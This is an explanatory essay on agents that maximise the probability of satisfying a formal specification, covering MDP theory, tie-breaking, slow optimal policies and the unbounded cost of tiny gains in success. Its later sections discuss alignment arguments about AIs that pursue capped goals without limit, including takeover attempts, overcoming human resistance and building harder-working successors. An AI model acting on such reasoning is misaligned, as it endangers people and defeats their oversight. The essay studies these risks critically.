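# What agents sacrifice when told to maximise the probability of satisfying a formal goal

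## Formal goals, policies and the probability of success

A formal goal is one so exact that every possible course of events either satisfies it or violates it. "Deliver the parcel" is too vague, while "The robot enters room 12 before noon with the parcel in its tray" is nearly formal but still needs a definition of "enters". Computer scientists call the formal statement a specification. They use specifications in verification, to check that a system subject to chance behaves as it should, and in planning, to compute behaviour for a robot or a program. A standard task in both fields is to find the behaviour that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

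An agent that only maximises its probability of success ignores money, time and damage unless the specification mentions them. It will spend any amount of money or time, and cause any amount of damage, for a slightly better chance of success. Researchers have tried ranking the objectives, constraining them, stopping at a threshold and penalising failure. These remedies all use the same few tools, which are simpler than their notation suggests.

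### States, actions and dead ends

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Verification papers often call it a strategy or a scheduler. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every policy has a definite probability of satisfying the specification, called its satisfaction probability.

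Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give a small example of a system with one task and four states: start, ready, done and failed. The only action from "start" leads to "ready", where the system can choose between two procedures. The safe one finishes the task with probability 0.3, returns the system to "start" with probability 0.6, and fails with probability 0.1. The risky one finishes or fails with probability 0.5 each. The system cannot leave "failed".

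In the four-state example, "failed" is a dead end, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define as a state from which the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0. Much of planning theory had assumed that there were no dead ends. Its standard model requires that some policy reach the goal with certainty from every state, so the only remaining problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld object that this excludes problems such as controlling a rover on Mars or a robot in a building with staircases. An earlier version of the four-state example met the requirement because the safe procedure never failed and a reset action led from "failed" back to "start", so a system that kept trying would succeed with probability 1. If the reset is removed and the safe procedure sometimes fails, no policy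 can guarantee success.

Frozen Lake is a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a gem. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a robot that tries to move right does so with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. A robot that falls into a hole in the ice can no longer reach the gem, and sometimes the only route to the gem runs beside a hole.

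### The highest possible chance of success

Write V(s) for the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal from state s. At the goal V is 1, and at a dead end it is 0. Everywhere else

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For a single action, the sum averages the values of the states that might come next, each weighted by its probability. The agent takes the action with the largest average.

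A short argument by contradiction, which Busatto-Gaston and her or his co-authors spell out, shows why no action can beat V(s).

No action can have an average above V(s). If one did, the agent could take it, act as well as possible afterwards, and reach the goal with a probability above V(s), but V(s) is by definition the highest probability achievable from s.

In the four-state example, "start" and "ready" have the same value, v, because "start" always leads to "ready". The risky procedure has a value of 0.5. The safe one has a value of 0.6v + 0.3, since it returns the system to "start" six times in ten. Solving v = 0.6v + 0.3 gives v = 0.75, which is higher than 0.5, so the best policy uses the safe procedure every time.

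Large models need a computer, and a common method is value iteration, which assigns 1 to the goal and 0 to everything else, then applies the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, each number is the best chance of success within n steps. For "ready", Forejt and colleagues obtain 0.5 after one round, 0.6 after three, 0.66 after five and about 0.749 after 23. With one step left, the risky procedure is better, and it loses its advantage only when there is time to try again.

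Starting from 0 matters because the equation can have solutions other than the true probabilities. If the example also had a "wait" action that left the system at "start", V(start) = 1 and V(ready) = 0.9 would satisfy the equation too, although no policy succeeds with probability above 0.75. Waiting would get the value 1 only because "start" had been assigned that value. The true probabilities are the least solution, which value iteration from 0 approaches from below.

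For goals of this kind, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, without memory or randomness. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, compute one for Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The players make a decision only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. In the model, which has about 22,500 states, picking from the fullest tree gives the highest probability of winning, 0.6314.

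In the same game, the best policy depends on the goal. The policy that is best for winning gets all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, whereas a policy that pursues only the cherries does so with probability 0.912. Volk and colleagues also let the probability of each face of the die vary by up to 1/36 from the fair value of 1/6. The best winning probability then lies anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961, depending on whether the variation works against the players or for them. A satisfaction probability holds for the model, so an agent that acts on a difference in the third decimal place is relying on the model to be that accurate.

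### From reaching a place to "visit A, then B, never C"

Many goals involve order or avoidance as well as arrival. Temporal logic can express them by adding operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). In linear temporal logic, or LTL, F means "eventually" and U means "until". Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a tool that computes policies for systems such as drones and mobile robots, and they list several common patterns:

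- reaching a goal: F goal
- reaching it without entering an unsafe region first: (¬unsafe) U goal
- reaching two goals in order: F (goal₁ ∧ F goal₂)
- staying safe for a fixed number of steps: "safe" holds at each of them

The instruction "Visit A, then B, and never C on the way" combines the patterns. If A, B and C are separate places, its formula is (¬C) U (A ∧ ((¬C) U B)).

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use an office robot with such a task. It must fetch coffee (A) and bring it to an office (B) without stepping on the decorations (C), which would break. The robot's position does not show how much of the task it has done. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) traces a successful run of the coffee-and-office part. The robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, moves left to the machine, then right,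 then down two squares to the office. It stands on its starting square twice and has to leave in a different direction each time, which no policy based only on its map position can do.

A small automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a machine with a handful of states that change when certain events happen:

1. It begins in the state "no coffee". Reaching the office there changes nothing.
2. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, the automaton moves to "has coffee".
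3. When the robot then reaches the office, the automaton moves to "success" and the run ends.
4. If the robot steps on a decoration before that, the run ends in failure.

Pairing each map position with each automaton state gives a new MDP, called the product, in which "starting square, no coffee" and "starting square, has coffee" are different states. The robot can therefore go left in one and down in the other. Satisfying the whole formula now means reaching any pair that contains "success", and every pair that contains "failure" is a dead end. The equation for V applies unchanged. Badings and colleagues solve their tasks this way, assigning the value 1 to the successful pairs, and the resulting policy only has to remember the current automaton state.

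Some goals are never finished. "Never C", taken literally, covers the time after the delivery as well, and another goal might be to reach a charging station and remain there. For these, Forejt and her or his co-authors

 use a richer kind of automaton and search the product for regions where the agent can stay for ever while meeting the goal. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching such a region, so the problem is again one of reaching certain states. The method has limits. In the worst case the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller than the model. A finite automaton also cannot keep an unlimited count, for instance of how often the robot has visited a room.

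The agent in the coffee task avoids the decorations only because a programmer labelled them and wrote a clause about them. Without the clause, a route across them would satisfy the formula just as well as a route around them.

### Success as a reward of 1

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, usually works with numerical rewards instead of formulas. The two meet when the reward R is 1 for a run that satisfies the specification and 0 for any other run. Its expected value is then

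E[R] = 1 · Pr(success) + 0 · Pr(failure) = Pr(success).

Maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the probability of success when success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for language models that train on mathematics or code with an automatic checker. Their training objective is the probability that the model produces an answer the checker accepts.

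A graded score can also be converted into a probability of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats a score between 0 and 1 as the chance that a run is labelled a "success", so a run that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of receiving the label. The policy with the highest expected score therefore also has the highest probability of success.

With discounting, the expected return no longer equals the probability of success. Many reinforcement-learning systems multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Early success counts for more than late success, so the agent may accept a somewhat lower chance of succeeding to finish sooner. The two quantities are equal when γ is 1.

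### A delivery robot with five options

A made-up case helps compare formulations. A robot has to deliver a parcel, and the specification is that the parcel arrives. It can take one of four routes or stay where it is. Each option leads to "delivered" with the probability shown and otherwise to a dead end. Costs are in arbitrary units, and "damage" means the robot breaks something the specification does not mention.

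| Option | Probability of success | Expected cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.999 | 1000 | yes |
| Route 2 | 0.99 | 60 | none |
| Route 3 | 0.99 | 20 | yes |
| Route 4 | 0.90 | 5 | none |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | none |

The equation for V uses only the five numbers in the second column. The largest is 0.999, so the probability maximiser takes route 1.

Maximising the probability of success leaves out cost, among other things. Kolobov and colleagues describe it as an ordinary planning problem with the cost function discarded. With the tutorial's figures for the four-state example, repeating the safe procedure until the task ends costs 12.5 on average and a single risky attempt costs 8, but the calculation that favoured the safe procedure used neither number.

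The objective also omits side effects, the changes an agent makes to the world that the specification does not mention. These can be harder to add to the objective than cost, which somebody has usually measured, because a side effect may have no number and perhaps nobody has thought of it.

The objective also does not rank policies that have exactly the same satisfaction probability. Routes 2 and 3 tie at 0.99, so if route 1 were closed, the maximiser would have no reason to prefer the one that breaks nothing. Language-model training has the same problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under a reward of 1 or 0, a model that always gives the same valid answer scores exactly as well as one that spreads its output over all the valid answers. In an MDP, the tied policies can include some that take a long, wandering path to the goal.

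## Equally successful policies and how ties are broken

With route 1 closed, routes 2 and 3 tie, so the delivery robot can take either or choose at random. If it takes the harmless route 2 with probability p and the damaging route 3 otherwise, its chance of success is 0.99p + 0.99(1 − p) = 0.99 for every p, while the chance of damage can be anything from 0 to 1. If the planning program keeps the first maximum it finds, whether the robot causes damage depends on the order in which a programmer listed the routes.

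Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a typical MDP has many optimal policies, and that reinforcement learning methods generally do not control which one they find. Ten situations with two equally good actions each can give 1,024 tied policies, and policies that randomise between those actions add more.

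### Why value-preserving actions may never reach the goal

An action a preserves the value of state s if

V(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

that is, if the best achievable chance of success is as high on average after the action as before it. It is tempting to compute V and then take any value-preserving action in each state. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for reaching a goal follows this rule, but that following it does not make a policy optimal.

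The four-state example shows why the rule is necessary. The best chance of success there is 0.75, and the risky procedure offers 0.5. Suppose a policy uses the safe procedure ten times and then, if the task is still unfinished, the risky one. It reaches the risky attempt with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and its chance of success from there drops from 0.75 to 0.5, so its overall chance of success is about 0.7485. The general proof works the same way. If a policy has some chance of reaching a point where it takes an action that lowers the value, switching to the best possible behaviour from that point on gives a strictly better policy.

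Adding a "wait" action, which leaves the system at "start", shows why the rule is not sufficient. The best achievable chance of success is 0.75 both before and after waiting, so waiting preserves the value. The system can wait a million times and still be able to achieve 0.75. But if it always waits, it succeeds with probability 0, although each of its actions satisfied the rule. V stays at 0.75 because it is the chance of success for a system that acts as well as possible from now on, which a system that always waits never does.

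A value-preserving policy is optimal exactly when its runs end at the goal or a dead end with probability 1. Under any value-preserving policy, the average of V over all the states the system might be in stays the same at every step. V is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end, so if every run eventually ends at one or the other, that average becomes the probability of having reached the goal, and the policy is optimal. A system that waits for ever at "start" keeps its value of 0.75 but never reaches the goal.

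A policy is guaranteed to achieve the maximum probability of success if, in each state, it gives every value-preserving action a fixed, nonzero chance. Wherever success is still possible, some sequence of those actions leads to the goal, so the system eventually either reaches the goal or loses any chance of reaching it. A policy that waits with probability 0.99 and proceeds with probability 0.01 still succeeds with probability 0.75, but it waits 99 times on average before each attempt. Making the chance of proceeding smaller lengthens the average wait without limit and leaves the probability of success unchanged.

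### Why the rule works for staying safe

Now let the goal be never to enter a bad state, and let V(s) be the highest probability of achieving it from state s. Busatto-Gaston et al. prove that a policy is optimal for this goal exactly when it takes only value-preserving actions. Their proof divides the states into three groups: bad states, where V is 0; secure states, from which some policy avoids the bad ones with certainty, so V is 1; and exposed states, where V is strictly between 0 and 1.

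A value-preserving action taken in a secure state can lead only to secure states, because an average of numbers no larger than 1 equals 1 only if all of them are 1. A secure agent therefore stays secure whichever of these actions it takes. In an exposed state, every action has some chance of bringing the agent closer to a bad state, so the probability that it is still exposed after n steps shrinks to 0 as n grows. Every run ends up either secure or bad, so the average of V becomes the probability of staying safe.

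When the goal is safety, waiting in a secure state does no harm, because a run in which nothing ever happens satisfies the goal. A list of allowed actions for each state therefore describes all the optimal policies, and another program can choose freely from the list. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compare this with shielding, a technique that restricts a learning agent to safe actions. They know of no exact finite description of all the optimal policies for reaching a goal. The coffee task also needs the extra care, because the robot must reach the office as well as avoid the decorations.

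### How planning algorithms remove traps

Planning researchers call a set of states a trap if a policy can circulate in it forever without reaching the goal. The underlying structure is an end component. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) defines this as a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 without leaving the set. All states in an end component have the same V, because an agent in one can always go to another first. "Start" with its waiting loop is an end component of one state.

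End components also interfere with the calculation of V. Value iteration from 0 does not show how close its current estimate is to V. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the common solution of running a second calculation down from 1, so that the true value lies between the two. In the example with "wait", the upper calculation gets stuck at the false solution mentioned earlier, 1 for "start" and 0.9 for "ready".

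The remedy is to shrink the end component. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a reduction that merges components with no way out into the failure state and turns each of the others into a single state. The equations then have only one solution. In the example, this removes the waiting loop, and the upper values fall to 0.75.

Some models are too large to build in full. For these, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, describe an earlier method called FRET, for "find, revise, eliminate traps":

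1. Give every state an optimistic value, usually 1 unless it is a known dead end, and search for a policy that looks best under those values.
2. Look for sets of states that such a policy would never leave and that do not contain the goal.
3. Collapse each set into one state, keeping only the actions that lead out of it.
4. Search again, and repeat until no traps remain.
5. In the final policy, make the agent move through each collapsed set so that it reaches the chosen exit with certainty.

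The original method looks for traps among all the tied actions. Kolobov and colleagues found that its relative efficiency was lowest on problems without dead ends. V is 1 everywhere in such problems, so every action ties, and the program has to build the graph of all of them before it can stop. Steinmetz and colleagues' version examines only the actions of the current policy, which let it solve 32% more benchmark problems with cycles. They also note that traps cannot occur if every action uses up part of a fixed budget, because the agent can never return to an earlier state.

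A ranking function can also rule out endless loops. It gives each state a number and requires the chosen action to have some chance of leading to a state with a lower number, which rules out waiting. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) uses ranking functions in certificates that let a separate program check a solver's answer.

### Slow but optimal policies on the frozen lake

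Removing traps ensures that the agent arrives eventually, but not that it arrives soon. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues measured the difference on Frozen Lake. Their ice is slightly less slippery than in the version described earlier, and away from walls the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 10/12, or about 0.83.

Storm, the model checker that computed the best policy for the Orchard game, also computed a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the gem on an example grid. That policy takes 345.34 steps on average in the runs that succeed. The robot loops in an area of six by three cells on the left, but eventually slips out and goes on to the gem. The looping takes time but doesn't lower the probability of success, so the moves preserve V.

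Another policy has exactly the same probability of success and needs only 33.85 steps. The researchers found it with an algorithm that minimises the number of steps among the tied policies. The shortest path has only 10 steps, but it runs beside a hole. There, the 33.85-step policy moves the robot up and back again until it happens to slip to the right, because aiming right would risk a slip into the hole. This delay improves the chance of success, but Storm's policy takes 311 more steps without improving it further.

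The researchers then generated 100 random grids of ten by ten cells. They put walls around the border and in each inner cell with probability 0.1, and holes in the remaining cells with the same probability, which gives about six holes per grid. The start and the target were random. Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps as the best tied policy in 9 out of 10 layouts, ten times as many in 69% of them, and at least a thousand times as many in 23%. Here are five of the layouts they list:

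| Highest probability of success | Length of shortest path | Expected steps, best tied policy | Expected steps, Storm's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 3.44 | 34.47 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 7.71 | 137.56 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 3.66 | 5,711.76 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

In the fourth layout, the target is three moves away and the robot can reach it with certainty, but the robot takes more than 5,700 steps on average to get there.

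The experiment shows that a standard tool can return a policy that is optimal for the question it was given but useless in practice. The exact ratios may not generalise, because they come from one tool on one kind of grid. Another solver, or the same one with its actions in a different order, might break the ties differently. The grids also have few holes and no time limit, which leaves a lot of room for harmless wandering. In the Orchard game, by contrast, the players cannot delay the end. If the die shows a basket while all four trees are full, the four choices tie by symmetry, and none of them makes the game longer. Where a robot can wander safely, however, delays could exceed the thousandfold ones seen in the experiment, because it can wander for any length of time before it sets off.

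A user can catch such a policy before a robot runs it. Volk and colleagues explain that Storm can output the policy it found and analyse it further, so the user could have Storm compute the expected number of steps. This only helps with quantities the user thinks to check.

### Breaking ties on purpose

Ties can also be useful, because they leave room to pursue something else without lowering the probability of success. One possibility is to leave the choice open. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute a multi-strategy, which allows a set of actions in each state rather than just one. The requirement must hold whichever allowed actions the agent takes. Each forbidden action incurs a penalty, and they search for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty.

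In one example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot sometimes blocks its way. The first robot must arrive within 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the multi-strategy allows both and forbids only a later move north. If the limit is 16 moves, the multi-strategy need not forbid anything. The extra options help if an action becomes unavailable while the robot is running, or if somebody adds a new requirement.

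With route 1 closed and a required success probability of 0.99, a multi-strategy for the delivery robot would allow both route 2 and route 3. Somebody who knew about the damage could then rule out route 3 without lowering the probability of success, but the method does not supply that knowledge. Dräger and colleagues also prove that finding the most permissive multi-strategy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Waiting loops also mean that there is not always a most permissive randomised multi-strategy. Forbidding a loop with any probability above 0 ensures that the agent eventually leaves, but if the loop is never forbidden, the agent may stay in it forever. Whatever probability above 0 is chosen, a smaller one would be more permissive and still work.

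Jhaveri and colleagues instead add a small penalty for departing from a reference policy and gradually reduce it to zero. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, the resulting policy chooses uniformly among all the optimal actions. This makes the outcome predictable in a way that ordinary reinforcement learning does not, but the robot in the delivery example would still take the damaging route half the time.

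Other researchers use ties to make an agent hard to predict, for instance so that an observer cannot tell where a security robot will go next. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) look for the policy with the highest entropy (the most unpredictable path) among those that satisfy a formula with a required probability. In one of their grids, the robot can complete its task with probability 1 in about 14 steps on average. If the researchers allow no more than that, the robot follows only the shortest paths. If they allow 60, it still succeeds with probability 1 but takes many different routes.

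They have to set a time limit because entropy often has no maximum without one. A robot that can return to where it was can always make its path less predictable by wandering longer. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) avoids this by maximising the average unpredictability per step, which a longer path does not automatically increase.

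## Paying any price for a slightly higher chance of success

When two policies are equally likely to succeed, choosing the better one doesn't reduce the chance of success. When one is more likely to succeed, the maximiser chooses it however high its cost. With route 1 open again, the delivery robot takes it at a cost of 1000, although route 2 has a cost of 60 and succeeds almost as often. Over a thousand deliveries, using route 1 gets nine more parcels delivered and adds 940,000 units of cost, or about 104,000 for each extra parcel.

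### A tiny gain at an enormous cost

Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that if a planner puts the probability of success first and uses cost only to break ties, there is no limit to the extra cost it may accept for a slightly higher chance of success. The theorem also covers pure probability maximisers, because they make the same choice whenever there is no tie.

Choose any cost L, however large, and any number δ above 0, however small. Then there is an MDP with two policies, π and π′, such that

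- π has a higher probability of success than π′, but by less than δ, and
- π costs more than π′, by more than L, on average over the runs that reach the goal.

The proof needs only one decision:

1. At the start the agent can take action a, which leads to the goal with certainty, or action b, which leads to the goal with probability P and otherwise to a dead end.
2. Pick P strictly between 1 − δ and 1. Choosing a instead of b then raises the probability of success by 1 − P, which is more than 0 and less than δ.
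3. Let b cost 1 and let a cost more than L + 1. Choosing a then costs more than L extra.
4. The maximiser takes a, because its probability of success is higher.

For example, let L be a billion and δ one in a million. Then P can be 0.9999995 and action a can cost 1,000,000,002. The agent accepts over a billion in extra cost to avoid a failure that would happen once in two million attempts.

The proof is short because the objective includes no trade-off between the probability of success and the cost. It also holds if the "cost" counts hours or broken vases instead of money. However, it shows only what can happen in some model. In a particular model, the last fraction of a per cent may add little to the cost, and whoever specifies the goal has to examine that model to find out.

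Freire and Delgado doubt that such a ranking matches what real decision-makers want, and they propose a utility that trades cost against success. In one example, a policy with a 0.90 chance of success costs 1000 and another with a 0.89 chance costs 1. A maximiser pays the extra 999 for one more percentage point whatever the goal is. Some people would do the same to survive an operation, but far fewer would do it to get a parcel delivered.

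### The river and the bridge

Freire and Delgado's main example is a person who wants to cross a river just above a waterfall. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the current carries the swimmer one square downstream. Anyone who reaches the waterfall drowns. Walking upstream first lowers the risk, at a cost of 1 unit per metre. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream makes crossing certain, so a person maximising the probability of crossing walks all the way to it.

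Nearly all of that walk is wasted. If the river is ten squares wide and each square is a metre, a swimmer who starts 100 metres upstream has less than a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of drowning. The maximiser walks another 9,900 metres to remove that risk.

Freire and Delgado ran their experiments on a grid of 5 by 100 squares. The agent starts near the waterfall, with the goal almost directly opposite and the bridge at the far end. Taking the bridge requires 201 moves: 98 up the bank, 4 across and 99 back down. They set the chance that the current pushes a swimmer downstream to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and in all three cases an agent that maximises its probability of reaching the goal takes the bridge.

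The rules of the grid also determine how many moves the alternatives take. Suppose the chance of a push is 0.4 and the agent swims straight across. Each push uses one move but saves one on the walk back down, so a successful crossing from row y always takes 2y + 1 moves.

| Where the agent crosses | Chance of failure | Moves if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Row 10 | about 1 in 170 | 21 |
| Row 20 | about 1 in 450,000 | 41 |
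| Row 30 | about 1 in 2 billion | 61 |
| Bridge, row 100 | 0 | 201 |

Crossing by the bridge instead of swimming from row 30 takes 140 more moves and prevents one failure in about two billion crossings, which is roughly 280 billion moves for each extra success. The maximiser also takes the bridge when the chance of a push is 0.8, where that choice looks far more sensible because the same swim fails about once in 27 attempts.

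Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, also criticise such planners for often giving up very efficient policies for negligible gains in safety. They ran one on several larger river grids. On a 35-by-35 grid, the route over the bridge takes 101 moves, and the planner's policy has a cost of exactly 101 when the chance of a push is 0.2 or 0.4. When the chance is 0.1, the cost is only 79, so the agent must enter the river before reaching the bridge. Only the bridge is certain to succeed, so the planner probably rounded the remaining risk to zero. Rounding can therefore limit what a maximiser gives up in practice, though at a level that nobody chose.

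### A broomstick that can never be certain

In the river problem, the agent knows when it has reached the other bank. Its probability of success is then 1, so it has nothing left to gain. Freire and Delgado's theorem shows how much a maximiser would sacrifice for a tiny increase in that probability, but not how often such an increase is available. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, argue that outside such models one is almost always available, because an agent can never be certain that it has succeeded.

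The usual example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, turns the scene into a formal goal by giving the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The broomstick maximises expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is at least 90% full by the deadline. This makes the goal less modest than it looks, although it concerns only one cauldron, has a deadline, and seems to need just a few buckets of water for the highest possible utility.

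The argument then needs three premises:

1. **No belief reaches certainty.** The broomstick's camera may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. Arbital appeals here to Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for claims about the world.
2. **Effort is free.** The utility function does not count buckets, or water on the floor.
3. **More effort always helps.** Some further action always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full.

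For every policy, then, there is a more laborious one with a higher expected utility. Suppose the broomstick is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full, and each further bucket halves its doubt. After ten more buckets the doubt is about one in a million, and the eleventh halves it again. No policy in this series is the best, whereas the finite models of planning theory always have a best policy. Only the broomstick's limits, such as its speed and water supply, determine how much it pours.

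Two published talks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss the broomstick. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares suggests why it might add extra water. The cauldron could have a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. His broomstick takes the best action it can find in the time available, so a more capable broomstick goes to greater lengths. In *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admits that a film is not evidence, imagines a robot with galaxy-scale technology that dumps vast volumes of water on the cauldron. It might also build more robots in case something happens to it, although nobody told it to reproduce.

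The second premise is true by construction, because Mickey left effort out of the utility function. The first does not apply to every agent. A simple controller that treats its level sensor as always correct stops once the sensor reads "full", because it assigns no probability to the reading being wrong. The planners in the river experiments likewise treat the agent's position as known. The premise does apply to agents that consider whether their own sensors and memories might be wrong, which a very capable agent probably would.

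### Exactly one million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a parallel argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that maximises the number of paperclips would turn everything it can reach into paperclips or the means of making them, and Bostrom argues that asking for just one million would not make it stop there. In a passage quoted by John Danaher in a review for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he reasons that a sensible agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to the hypothesis that it has not yet made a million, so it should keep making paperclips, "all appearances notwithstanding".

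If an AI is told to make exactly one million paperclips, a surplus paperclip might count as a failure, so the AI puts its extra effort into checking rather than making more. The limit on paperclips does not limit how much checking it does. Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since restated the argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could still spend energy on making extra sure the car was red and on defences to stop anyone painting it blue. They think an AI with many goals would be no safer, because a single goal that it is never certain of having achieved could absorb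 whatever resources the others leave over.

An agent whose goal is "the car stays red" has a reason to guard the car indefinitely. Changing the goal to "the car is red at noon on Friday" removes the reason to guard it after the deadline, but doesn't limit the agent's effort before then. This is why Arbital's broomstick floods the workshop even though it has to finish by 1 pm.

### When extra effort backfires

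The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A broomstick that keeps walking back and forth with heavy buckets may eventually knock the cauldron over. Drastic measures are riskier because other people may try to stop them, as Mickey does in the film when he tries to destroy the broomstick.

Suppose an AI is 99.9999% certain that it has met its goal of making a million paperclips. Seizing every factory on Earth to build a perfect counting machine could raise its probability of success by at most one in a million. If the plan had even a one in a thousand chance of provoking people into destroying the paperclips, a maximiser would reject it, because the added risk would be greater than the possible gain.

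This objection is strong against the claim that the agent would take extreme measures as a matter of course. It is weaker against the claim that the agent would never stop, because the agent can choose which extra effort to make. It can skip the risky plan and add a second sensor, then a third. It would stop only if no further action could raise its chance of success. Human resistance also protects people only as long as it could succeed. An agent strong enough to end the resistance might raise its chance of success by doing so.

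In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rational choice biases even these agents towards options that leave less to chance. This bias counts against a risky takeover, but it favours the third sensor and a fence around the cauldron.

### Fewer gambles under a cap

A capped goal may still be much less dangerous than an open-ended one. Suppose two AIs have each made a million paperclips, and each can attempt a takeover that would yield 10¹⁵ paperclips with probability 0.01 and otherwise leave it with none. An AI maximising the expected number of paperclips would make the attempt, because it yields 10¹³ on average, ten million times what the AI already has. An AI maximising the probability of having made a million would not, because the attempt would cut that probability from nearly 1 to 0.01.

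This reply denies the third premise only for risky effort and does not dispute the other two. It implies that every low-effort check that makes the capped AI more confident also makes a takeover less attractive, because there is less doubt left to remove. At 99.9% confidence, a takeover has to be at least 99.9% reliable to be worth attempting, and at 99.9999% its chance of failure has to be a thousand times smaller. Greater intelligence might therefore make the AI more cautious if it improves these checks faster than it improves the takeover plans, but there is no general reason to expect that it will.

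The reply also assumes that a failed takeover would undo the goal. If the million paperclips are in a vault that nobody would bother to open, the AI loses nothing by trying and failing. And the cap does not protect against harm that carries no risk for the AI, such as flooding a workshop that nobody is guarding.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying unintended preferences that AIs may develop, such as a preference for a high score from a grader, when this takes few resources and the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously. It argues that refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. If the cauldron argument is right, however, a preference that is easy to satisfy once may take a lot of resources to satisfy beyond all doubt. The proposal looks most promising for an AI that accepts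 the score it sees without worrying about whether it is real.

### Giving effort a price

People do not check the stove all night, because they also want to sleep. Likewise, when an agent has several aims, each recount of its paperclips takes time from the others, so no single goal need take up all its effort. But the agent does no less overall, because the time it saves on counting goes to its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about mixed preferences, arguing that adding one insatiable preference to any number of satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable.

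A designer could instead make the agent dislike effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do the job for it. Whether that would happen depends on what the designer counts as effort. If only the agent's own work counts, it can lower its total by delegating. The designer could prevent this by also counting everything that others do and use on the agent's behalf, but somebody would then have to measure all of that.

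They also predict that training an AI to be lazy would change it only superficially, and that the change would not last in a system capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a plan to try as hard as possible has a simpler structure than a plan to make a limited effort without building anything that tries harder. They present no experiment on this, so the prediction depends on their view of what training tends to produce.

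### What "fill the cauldron" means to a language model

All of this assumes that the instruction becomes a utility function whose value is either 1 or 0, and that the agent maximises it literally. But a person who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flood, and a system that understands the request will have a different goal, which includes using only a sensible amount of effort. On this view, the mistake is turning the instruction into that utility function, which happens before any of the premises apply.

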